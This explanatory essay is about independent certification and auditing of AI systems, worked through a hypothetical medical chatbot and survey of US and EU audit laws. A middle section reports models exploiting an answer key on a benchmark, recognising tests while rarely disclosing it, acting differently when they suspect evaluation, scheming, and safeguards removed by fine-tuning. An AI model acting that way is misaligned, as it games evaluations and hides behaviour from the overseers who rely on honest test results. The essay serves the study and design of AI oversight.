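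Laboratories that rely on human senses handle this by requiring examiners to show that they are reliable first. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) gives the example of a smell test whose result counts only if the examiner has shown at least 99.5% reliability in a daily proficiency test. The chatbot's criteria could similarly require the grader to flag at least 95 of 100 replies known to be dangerous before the laboratory may use it.

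### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

A laboratory that checks whether a refrigerator keeps food below 4 °C faces a simpler version of the certifier's problem. Its thermometer is slightly uncertain, so when it reads 3.9 °C the true temperature might be 4.1 °C. Accredited laboratories settle such cases with a decision rule. The main guide to these rules is *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the worldwide association of bodies that accredit laboratories.

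Under *simple acceptance*, the laboratory passes anything that measures within the limit. An item that measures exactly at the limit may have a 50% chance of being over it, so ILAC also calls this "shared risk". UKAS adds that simple acceptance is valid only with a cap on the uncertainty, and that a decision that never considers uncertainty is "worthless". The alternative is a *guard band*, a safety margin inside the limit. If the margin equals the usual 95% uncertainty, an item that just passes has only a 2.5% chance of being over the limit.

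The guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. Police who measure a driver's speed must be very confident that the driver broke the speed limit before they issue a ticket, so the driver gets the benefit of the doubt. Anti-doping laboratories likewise add a margin above the permitted level before they report an athlete.

Applied to 400 questions and a limit of 1%, these rules give very different results.

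| Rule | Most dangerous replies allowed | Chance that a chatbot with a 2% rate passes | Chance that a chatbot with a 0.25% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass only if 95% confident that the rate is at most 1% | 0 | 0.03% | 37% |
| Pass if the measured rate is at most 1% | 4 | 10% | over 99% |
| Refuse only if 95% confident that the rate is over 1% | 8 | 59% | over 99% |

An advertisement that the chatbot "meets the 1% limit" would be consistent with any of the three rules. The rule matters at least as much as the limit, so a certificate that doesn't state its rule gives a buyer little information.

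Under ILAC's approach, the customer chooses the decision rule and so accepts the risk of a wrong decision. This works when a factory orders a test of its own thermometers. But if a developer orders a test of a medical chatbot, the developer chooses the rule and patients are harmed by the mistakes. The hospital association should therefore set the rule, and the rule should deny certification when the results leave doubt about dangerous medical advice. As the last column of the table shows, a strict rule on a small test also rejects most of the good chatbots, and patients lose something if a useful service never opens. The developer can reduce the risk of a wrong rejection by paying for a larger test, but patients have no way to reduce their risk from a wrong approval.

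The strict rule is not right for everything. For a tool that suggests titles for hospital newsletters, simple acceptance would do.

### Writing down the decision

ILAC also describes rules with more than two outcomes. A result inside the limit but within the guard band can be a "conditional pass", and one slightly over the limit a "conditional fail". One dangerous reply in 400 would be a conditional pass. That wording is risky for a product on public sale, because the developer will advertise the pass and leave out "conditional". One of UKAS's examples has a "retest" outcome for inconclusive results, which suits the chatbot better.

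The certifier then writes its reasons. For the chatbot, it would state that the laboratory did its work properly, that the measured rate was 0.25%, that the upper bound was 1.2% before allowing for grader error and 1.5% after, and that the developer has not shown that the rate is at most 1%. It should add what would change the decision, such as a new test of 1,000 fresh questions with a better grader and at most four dangerous replies. The developer can then see that the refusal is not a finding that its chatbot is dangerous, and the next certifier can see why this one refused. Decisions to certify need reasons just as much, particularly if the certifier accepted something that the criteria did not foresee.

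### What separation cannot repair

A careful handover between two independent bodies can still produce a wrong certificate if the test itself has a fault that both bodies accept.

#### Testing the wrong thing

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 used an answer key on BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to measure research on the web. The model worked out from the style of the questions which benchmark it was probably facing, then found the key. Its score therefore partly measured its ability to find answer keys, and that would have been true even if an independent laboratory had run the test flawlessly and an independent certifier had checked every sum.

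The medical chatbot has a less obvious version of the problem. The laboratory counts dangerous replies, but the hospital cares about patients who come to harm. A chatbot could avoid nearly all dangerous replies by telling everyone to see a doctor, which would not help patients who cannot get an appointment. No division of labor between the laboratory and the certifier would reveal this failure, but a second criterion would, such as the share of simple questions that the chatbot answers usefully.

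#### Finding nothing

A test can also look for an ability that a model should not have, such as breaking into computer networks. The 1.2% bound from the 400 questions doesn't apply to such a test. It holds because the laboratory's questions resemble those of ordinary patients, but an attacker doesn't pick questions at random and needs to find only one unusual way of asking that works.

Testers also stop when their budget runs out. AISI normally limits each of its cybersecurity tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Shah reports that AISI considers this limit low, has used up to 100 million tokens in experiments, and expects models to do better with more tokens. Testers can miss an ability by chance too, because a model with a 10% chance of completing an attack on each attempt will fail all ten of ten attempts about 35% of the time.

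A certifier should describe a clean result by saying that a named team, with a stated budget and stated access, could not get this version to do this task. AISI wrote in its early account that the science was too young for outside evaluations to work as "certification", meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. Its methods have improved since, but even with better methods, a clean result still depends on how much effort the testers made. Tests can support the more modest claim that a system's rate of ordinary mistakes is low, so a certifier can certify that.

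#### Systems that recognise the test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. The laboratories had measured the emissions correctly. Researchers at West Virginia University had raised concerns the year before, after measuring emissions from cars as they drove them on ordinary roads.

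AI models may do something similar without an engineer telling them to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that cheema discusses, 43% of transcripts scored high for treating the situation as a test and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching a model's written reasoning for the word "test" would therefore miss most cases in which it recognizes one.

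A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it, and the evidence on whether recognition changes behavior is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models in chat and in control of simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But in one episode, a model poured a liquid after reasoning that it was in a simulated test, that the right answer might be to refuse, and that the testers probably wanted it to pour anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects earlier studies, some of which found that test awareness goes with safer behavior, while another found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested barely changes the answers of openly available models.

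OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a difference in the opposite direction. Models that reason a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them. cheema complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 barely estimates how much test awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

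A certifier therefore cannot apply a standard correction. Vishwarupe and colleagues show that averaging does not help either. If an evaluator averages results across test-like and realistic situations, a model that behaves perfectly in tests and badly in use scores the same as one that behaves well half the time in both. The evaluator has to report results for the two kinds of situation separately.

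In their worked example, a model schemes (covertly works against its instructions) in 5% of test cases, against a limit of 10%. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 points higher in real use, the estimate becomes 25% and the model fails. The patient chatbot measured 0.25% against a limit of 1%, so the claim fails if the rate in use is more than 0.75 points higher. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors issue a restricted claim stating the test conditions. If the model recognised the test, a finding that it *can* do something dangerous still holds, but a claim that it *rarely* does something is weaker, and a claim that it stays under a limit may be reversed.

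Comparing episodes in which a model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't, as *SayDo* does, works only while there are enough of both. It fails if the model suspects a test nearly every time, or if it rarely states its suspicions and many episodes end up in the wrong group. The better method is to measure in real use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. OpenAI does this partly by taking real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a model continue them. It warns that when a model uses tools, simulated responses from those tools can still reveal the test.

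The patient chatbot is an easier case because it only answers questions. If the laboratory sends questions that real patients asked, through the hospital's own website and at an ordinary pace, the chatbot has little way to tell that it is being tested. After launch, the certifier could also have doctors grade a random sample of real conversations every month, with the patients' consent. If the error rate in those conversations is clearly higher than in the test, the test underestimated it, whatever the reason.

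#### Tests that wear out

In an essay from summer 2026, Gasser and colleagues start from the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that people who know how they are judged begin to work towards the measure instead of the goal behind it. They argue that this happens unusually fast in AI, because developers train models towards benchmark scores and no human has to understand the test and plan how to beat it. In their view, better tests only delay the problem. They want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, and institutions whose main task is to check whether the tests still work.

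"Inevitable" may be too strong. OpenAI's tests remained partly useful for comparing models even though the models reasoned about the tests, and a developer can hardly train on questions it has never seen. But a certifier who uses the same 400 questions every year should expect inflated scores. The developer will learn the questions from its own records even if the laboratory never publishes them, and a chatbot adjusted to fix last year's failures will do better on those questions than on others.

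A certifier can watch for the signs that Gasser and colleagues list:

- scores that suddenly reach the maximum
- leading systems that all score about the same
- scores that rise while results in real use do not
- test questions that turn up in training data

The laboratory can also measure directly how well its old questions still work. If it asks half old questions and half new ones, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice on 0.2% of the old and 1.5% of the new, the old questions are no longer a reliable test. ISED suggests holding some questions back for the same purpose. The test needs to be large, because a gap of that size could easily be chance with only 200 questions in each half.

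Gasser and colleagues also want several evaluators with different incentives. For the chatbot, a patients' organisation could write some of the test questions. It has no reason to make them easy, and it knows what patients ask when they are frightened or in pain.

### Scope and expiry

While the developer waits for a new test, it sends the hospital the system card for the AI model the chatbot is built on. The card is long and detailed, and it reports that the model does well on medical questions. The hospital's managers are impressed and consider opening the service without a certificate.

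Every number in the card may be correct, but the card covers only the model as its maker tested it. Patients will use the model with the developer's instructions to keep replies short, a library of hospital leaflets, and a link to the hospital's appointment records. The model may give the right dose on its own but repeat an old one from an outdated leaflet. The chatbot might also follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a document it reads. The developer may also have trained the model further on its own data. In 2024 Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of a commercial model with ten training examples, for less than a dollar, and found that even harmless extra training could weaken them. The chatbot did not exist when the model's maker wrote the card, so the maker could not have tested any of this.

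A busy manager who finds the developer's SOC 2 report and AI management certificate in the same folder can easily assume that one of them covers the chatbot's advice.

A certificate for the chatbot would mislead in the same way if it did not state its scope plainly. The certifier might write that the certificate covers version 4.2 on the hospital's website, answering typed questions in English from adults about symptoms and medicines, and that a test on 1,000 questions in November 2026 showed, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of its answers give dangerous advice. The certificate should also list what the certifier did not examine, such as questions about children, other languages, photographs and the link to the records. If the hospital then adds a Spanish version, its staff can see that the certificate does not cover it.

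The statement also needs an expiry date, perhaps six months away for a product that changes often, but some events should end the certificate sooner. AISI's early account suggests testing again after a significant update, a new tool or further training, and when outsiders find new ways around a system's safeguards. A certificate can therefore go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. OpenAI similarly says that its own evidence may be enough for one generation of models and not for the next.

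If every small change ended the certificate, developers would delay repairs to avoid paying for a new test. Gasser and colleagues describe a compromise in American rules for medical devices. A company whose device contains AI submits a plan listing the changes it expects to make and how it will check each one. For the chatbot, the certifier could allow new leaflets if the chatbot passes a laboratory test of 299 questions about their contents, and require a full test if the developer replaces the underlying model. The developer would have to tell the certifier about every change, and the hospital should be able to compare the version number on its website with the one on the certificate.

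## Overseeing the certifiers

The hospital association now has a certifier that refused a certificate and gave good reasons, but it can't tell whether the next certifier will be as careful. It could pay someone to check the certifier, but then somebody should check that person too, and so on. Existing regimes stop after two or three steps and rely on accreditation, accreditors who check one another, public inspectors, the courts, or a mixture of these.

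### Where existing regimes stop

An accreditation body such as Britain's UKAS reads a certifier's files, interviews its staff and watches some of its audits. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, requires a full reassessment at least every five years, with visits in between. An accreditation body may not sell certification or advice itself. The people who assess a certifier may not decide whether to accredit it, so measuring is separated from certifying at this level too, though within a single organisation.

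The accreditation bodies then examine one another. Every few years, a team from several of them visits a body, watches its assessors at work, and reports to a committee of members, which decides whether the others will recognise that body's accreditations. Two worldwide associations, ILAC for laboratories and the International Accreditation Forum for certifiers, ran this system until they merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation on 1 January 2026.

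Each layer sees less of the work than the one below it. Suppose a certifier issues 100 certificates a year and its accreditor examines three of the files. The hospital's file then has a 3% chance of being examined. If peer evaluators look at one in ten of the accreditor's assessments, the chance that they see the hospital's file is 0.3%. The upper layers will therefore rarely catch any particular wrong certificate. They can find a certifier whose procedures are generally bad, and they give every certifier a reason to take care, because it doesn't know which files the accreditor will pick.

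A public inspector answers to politicians. This works as long as the politicians want strict inspections, and the recent upheaval at the PCAOB shows that they may not.

Courts can hold certifiers accountable without an inspector by making them compensate the victims of their mistakes, but this can take many years. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and the company hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the implants, although it had to act on signs of a problem. French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women who had received the implants in 2021, more than ten years after the implants left the market.

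### Is peer evaluation circular?

If the British and German accreditors each rely on the other to establish their own competence, the claim that they are competent is circular. This does not make the claim that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in at most 1% of cases circular, because neither accreditor produced the test results.

The larger danger is that certifiers who review one another have a reason to be lenient, because each will be reviewed in turn. American audit firms reviewed one another before 2002. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Arthur Andersen announced that Deloitte had given it a clean review, which had not covered the Enron audit. According to press reports, no large firm had failed a review in about 25 years. Perhaps they all deserved to pass, but investors learn little from a review that no one fails. For auditors of listed companies, Congress replaced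 peer review with oversight by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

Accreditation bodies in the EU have less reason to be lenient with each other. EU law allows only one per country and bars it from making a profit or competing with the others, so a lenient accreditor gains no customers. But they share a standard and much of their training, so they probably miss some of the same problems.

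Physical testing also benefits from an outside check. Accreditors expect laboratories to take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares the results. A laboratory that finds half as much lead in a water sample as the others has to explain why, even if its paperwork looks good.

An organiser could do the same for AI by altering a chatbot to give dangerous advice on a known 2% of typical questions and sending it to every accredited laboratory. A laboratory that asks 1,000 such questions should find about 20 dangerous replies, and chance alone would produce ten or fewer only about 1% of the time. A laboratory that reported eight would have a problem with its graders or questions that even a friendly colleague could not explain away.

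### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. California is the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law-firm summary (Mondaq, 2026). *AB 1405* sets up a compulsory register of auditors (CalMatters, 2026). *SB 813* lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, 2026).

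| | AB 1405: registered auditors | SB 813: designated verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Anyone who sells a covered audit | Nobody; designation is voluntary |
| What the state examines at entry | No test of competence | Expertise, methods, conflicts of interest |
| Payment by the audited company | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but never dependent on the result |
| How an auditor loses its place | Removal for a violation, after notice and a chance to correct it | Suspension or termination, under procedures still to come |
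| Deadline in the law | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that tests the chatbot against the hospital's own 1% limit would probably not have to register, so its absence from the list would prove nothing.

AB 1405 nearly follows the rule that nobody should certify their own results. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any system, control or assessment that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the audited company. A laboratory that had tested a product for its developer could not later audit controls that depend on that test. But the law doesn't require a second person to review the audit, so one auditor may both gather the evidence and sign the conclusion. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

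Another clause could create the problem this ban is meant to prevent. For each fault it finds, the auditor must describe measures that would fix it, where appropriate. If the company adopts them, the same auditor may examine them the following year. It is unclear whether a detailed recommendation counts as "materially designing" a control, and the agency in charge should settle this before the first audits. The legislature also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. Earlier versions barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only forbids seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

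Registration is weak evidence of competence. An auditor sends the Government Operations Agency its standards, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes these with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. Anyone may report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate. The law does not provide for routine inspections.

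SB 813 is closer to accreditation. An applicant has to show its qualifications and explain which benchmarks and methods it will use, and the agency judges the applicant without judging any AI system. The ban on pay that depends on the result prevents the crudest deal, but a developer can still reward a friendly verifier with next year's contract, as plants in Gujarat could. Payment in kind is also a grey area. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack ran on credits that OpenAI paid for, and the headline gives the token cost as $400,000. METR takes no fee, and an investigation of that size needs computing power, but a state that wants to know who funds a verifier should count such credits.

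The agency must also let companies reuse earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements. Mondaq gives ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 as examples of work that might count, subject to a gap analysis. The gap is large for a chatbot because neither involves testing its answers to medical questions.

#### What an audit is worth in court

Lawmakers changed several times how much weight a verifier's approval should carry. An early version of SB 813 would have had private organisations certify developers, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A later version would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no commission and no certificate. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under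 a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

A conclusive audit would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. A developer with a 5% chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit would gain $10 million on average from a certificate that blocked the suit, whether or not its chatbot was safe. Under the final wording, the patient's lawyers can ask the court to look at who chose the questions and who paid for the test, so a careless audit is worth less. The wording is vague, though, and nobody knows yet how much weight judges and juries will give an audit.

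#### Deadlines and the November report

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for designated verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months ahead of the law's deadline. Summaries give different dates for the register. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027, while Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 in its main text and 1 December in its closing list. December is more likely, because The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Newsom as saying that the order brought oversight of auditors forward "by a full year". Mondaq reports that the ban on unregistered audits still begins in January 2029.

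The order also asked for expert advice by 16 November. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes going much further than either law. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). In an emergency, state officials could order a developer to shut down a model immediately, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

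CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the license of a verifier that lacks independence or expertise, and should consider assigning verifiers itself. The month before, Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing program. Where audits remain voluntary, the surcharge could discourage them by making each one more expensive.

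None of these proposals is law. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and the provider has to show that a system meets them before selling it. Only some types of system need an outsider to check this.

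| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and border control | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official EU standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | A notified body, under the rules for that product |

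A notified body is a certifier that a national authority has approved for this work. The provider of a hiring tool instead declares its own system compliant and puts the CE mark on it, which signals that a product meets EU rules. If a notified body took part, the mark includes its identification number, so a buyer can tell the two cases apart.

The patient chatbot could belong in the last row or in none. If its developer markets it as a tool for diagnosis, EU medical device law will probably apply, and a notified body may have to approve it. If the developer calls it a source of general health information, the chatbot may fall outside both laws. The developer therefore has some control, through how it describes the product, over whether anyone checks its work.

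The independence rules for notified bodies resemble those for financial auditors. A notified body may not have helped to design, sell or use the systems it assesses, and may not advise on them. The pay of its managers and assessors may not depend on the number of assessments they do or on the results, and it normally has to carry liability insurance. The rules on evidence are stricter than in most schemes. For biometric systems, the notified body can see the training and test data, and if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. At the national authorities that approve notified bodies, the people who assess an applicant may not be the ones who decide whether to approve it.

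TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it approved the quality system behind the faulty implants. After that scandal, the EU kept private certifiers but required those for medical devices to make unannounced visits. Teams from several countries and the European Commission now jointly examine these certifiers. The AI Act leaves more of this oversight to each national authority, although the Commission can investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt.

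Most of this is still untested. The EU has postponed the duties for the listed uses and for biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and does not require them to be certified. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how the developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the most serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and still find no suitable evaluator. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports to the EU's AI Office. No independent party has to approve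 the release, but the Office can afterwards demand information, run its own evaluations and propose changes.

### Audits without oversight of the auditors

New York City requires audits of hiring software, but nobody licenses or inspects the auditors. Since July 2023, employers who use software to screen job candidates have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. It must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may legally keep using a tool with a very poor result.

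In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The law covers only software that heavily influences an employment decision, and each employer judges whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or has no such software. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that its vague definitions left auditors, vendors and employers to work out for themselves who counted as independent.

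The city enforced the law mainly by waiting for complaints, and received two in two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of this enforcement. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. Some of those might not hold up, but the gap is large, and it came to light only because an outsider rechecked the city's cases.

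Complaints are a poor basis for enforcement when the people affected cannot see the problem. A rejected candidate doesn't know how the software scored other people, and a patient who got a bad answer doesn't know that the laboratory discarded 12 conversations. California's register also depends on reports of misconduct. AB 1405 partly makes up for this by protecting auditors' employees who report their employer, because they see the files.

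Illinois may be about to repeat New York's experience on a larger scale. A law signed on 6 July 2026 makes it the first state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). From 2028, an auditor must examine whether each company followed its safety plan. An opinion piece in The Korea Times, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), notes that the law requires auditors to be competent and forbids shared financial interests, but creates no license, register or disciplinary board. It doubts that anyone is ready. The large accounting firms know how to audit and will hire technical staff, but they still have to build expertise in advanced AI into their audit methods. The specialist laboratories test models rather than audit compliance, and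 many have research ties with the companies. Illinois avoids New York's problem of employers deciding for themselves whether the law applies, because its law covers developers whose models are trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. But a company can still pass its audit by writing a modest safety plan and following it.

### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in 2023. The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to invent better tests and could do so faster than civil servants. A regulator whose clients missed the targets would lose its license. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's November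 report, which adopts some of this approach.

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a voluntary version in which the state sets safety goals and authorises a market of verifiers, who develop the technical criteria and check products against them (Fathom, 2026). A developer whose product passes would earn a seal of approval and support for its defence if it is sued. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a study of the idea.

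Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that verifiers will compete on speed and leniency. Credit rating agencies also had government certification, which did not stop rating shopping before 2008. Penalties came late and never threatened the agencies' survival. In Scholl's view, auditors have also faced light penalties. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000, and governments have avoided closing large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few.

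A hypothetical calculation shows when the threat of losing a license is enough to keep a verifier strict. Suppose a strict verifier earns $10 million a year, and a lenient one earns $14 million because some developers prefer it. Each year the state has a chance q of noticing the leniency and revoking the license. With future income discounted at 10% a year, strictness is worth $10 million ÷ 0.1 = $100 million, and leniency is worth $14 million ÷ (0.1 + q). Leniency is more profitable only if q is below 4%, so a state with a handful of competent inspectors could probably prevent it.

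If the other verifiers are already lenient, most developers will leave a strict one. If it keeps only $2 million of business a year, strictness is worth $20 million, and leniency is more profitable unless the state has more than a 60% chance of catching it each year. Rating agencies are in a similar position. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest where developers can choose and switch verifiers, and much weaker where the state assigns them, because a lenient reputation no longer brings in customers.

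Ship inspection supports both sides. Governments license private firms called classification societies to inspect ships, and the shipowner chooses one and pays it. The tanker Erika held valid certificates from the Italian society RINA when it broke up off Brittany in December 1999, and French courts later held RINA partly responsible for the oil spill. The EU kept the private societies but tightened supervision. It now inspects each society at least every two years and can fine it or withdraw recognition. A shipowner who switches societies also has to deal with the repairs that the previous one demanded. Large oil spills have become much rarer since then, although double hulls and inspections in port also helped.

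A similar rule would suit AI verifiers. A developer could still change verifiers, but the new one would receive the old one's file, including any refusal.

Fathom's plan has another weakness, because the same verifier would develop the criteria, run the tests and award the seal. The state would judge the verifier by results, but these take years to appear, and nobody may notice harm that is spread thinly over many patients. California's November report divides the work better. The state would write the standards, verifiers would run the tests, and regulators would see the full findings and could act on them. American voting machines are certified in a similar way. This arrangement also needs officials who understand the findings, as the FAA's experience with Boeing's flight software shows.

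### An inspector for AI auditors

Several researchers want an AI equivalent of the PCAOB. Raji, Xu and colleagues propose a national body to accredit and oversee auditors, and rights of access for those auditors, in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that fixed audit standards would soon be out of date, and want a permanent board to keep revising them. Licensing determines who may enter the market, and inspectors continue to check their work afterwards.

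Experience with financial audit supports inspecting the auditors. Foreign companies reported more of their own problems once the PCAOB could inspect their auditors, and the Comptroller's review in New York suggests that an enforcer can miss a lot when no one checks its work. An inspector of AI auditors would face extra difficulties. It would compete for staff with the companies and the auditors, in a field with only a few dozen suitable organisations. If it hired mostly from them, its inspectors would be judging former colleagues. It would also depend on the companies for access to their models, unless a law gave it that right.

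An inspector of AI certifiers does have one advantage over an inspector of accounts, who arrives long after the stock count. A developer can keep an exact copy of the tested model, so the inspector can ask it new questions and have different doctors grade the replies. Repeating even a much smaller share of tests than the 20% repeated in Gujarat would give AI assurance its first independent estimate of how often certifiers are wrong. The inspector should publish that figure for each certifier, along with its method and enough data for researchers to check the inspector's work, as the Comptroller checked the city's.

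The hospital association can get part of this by contract. It could choose a certifier whose accreditation covers the product, not just the developer's management system, ask how many certificates the certifier refused last year, and keep the right to have another laboratory regrade some of the replies. If the certifier has never refused anyone, the association should find out why before it opens the chatbot to patients.
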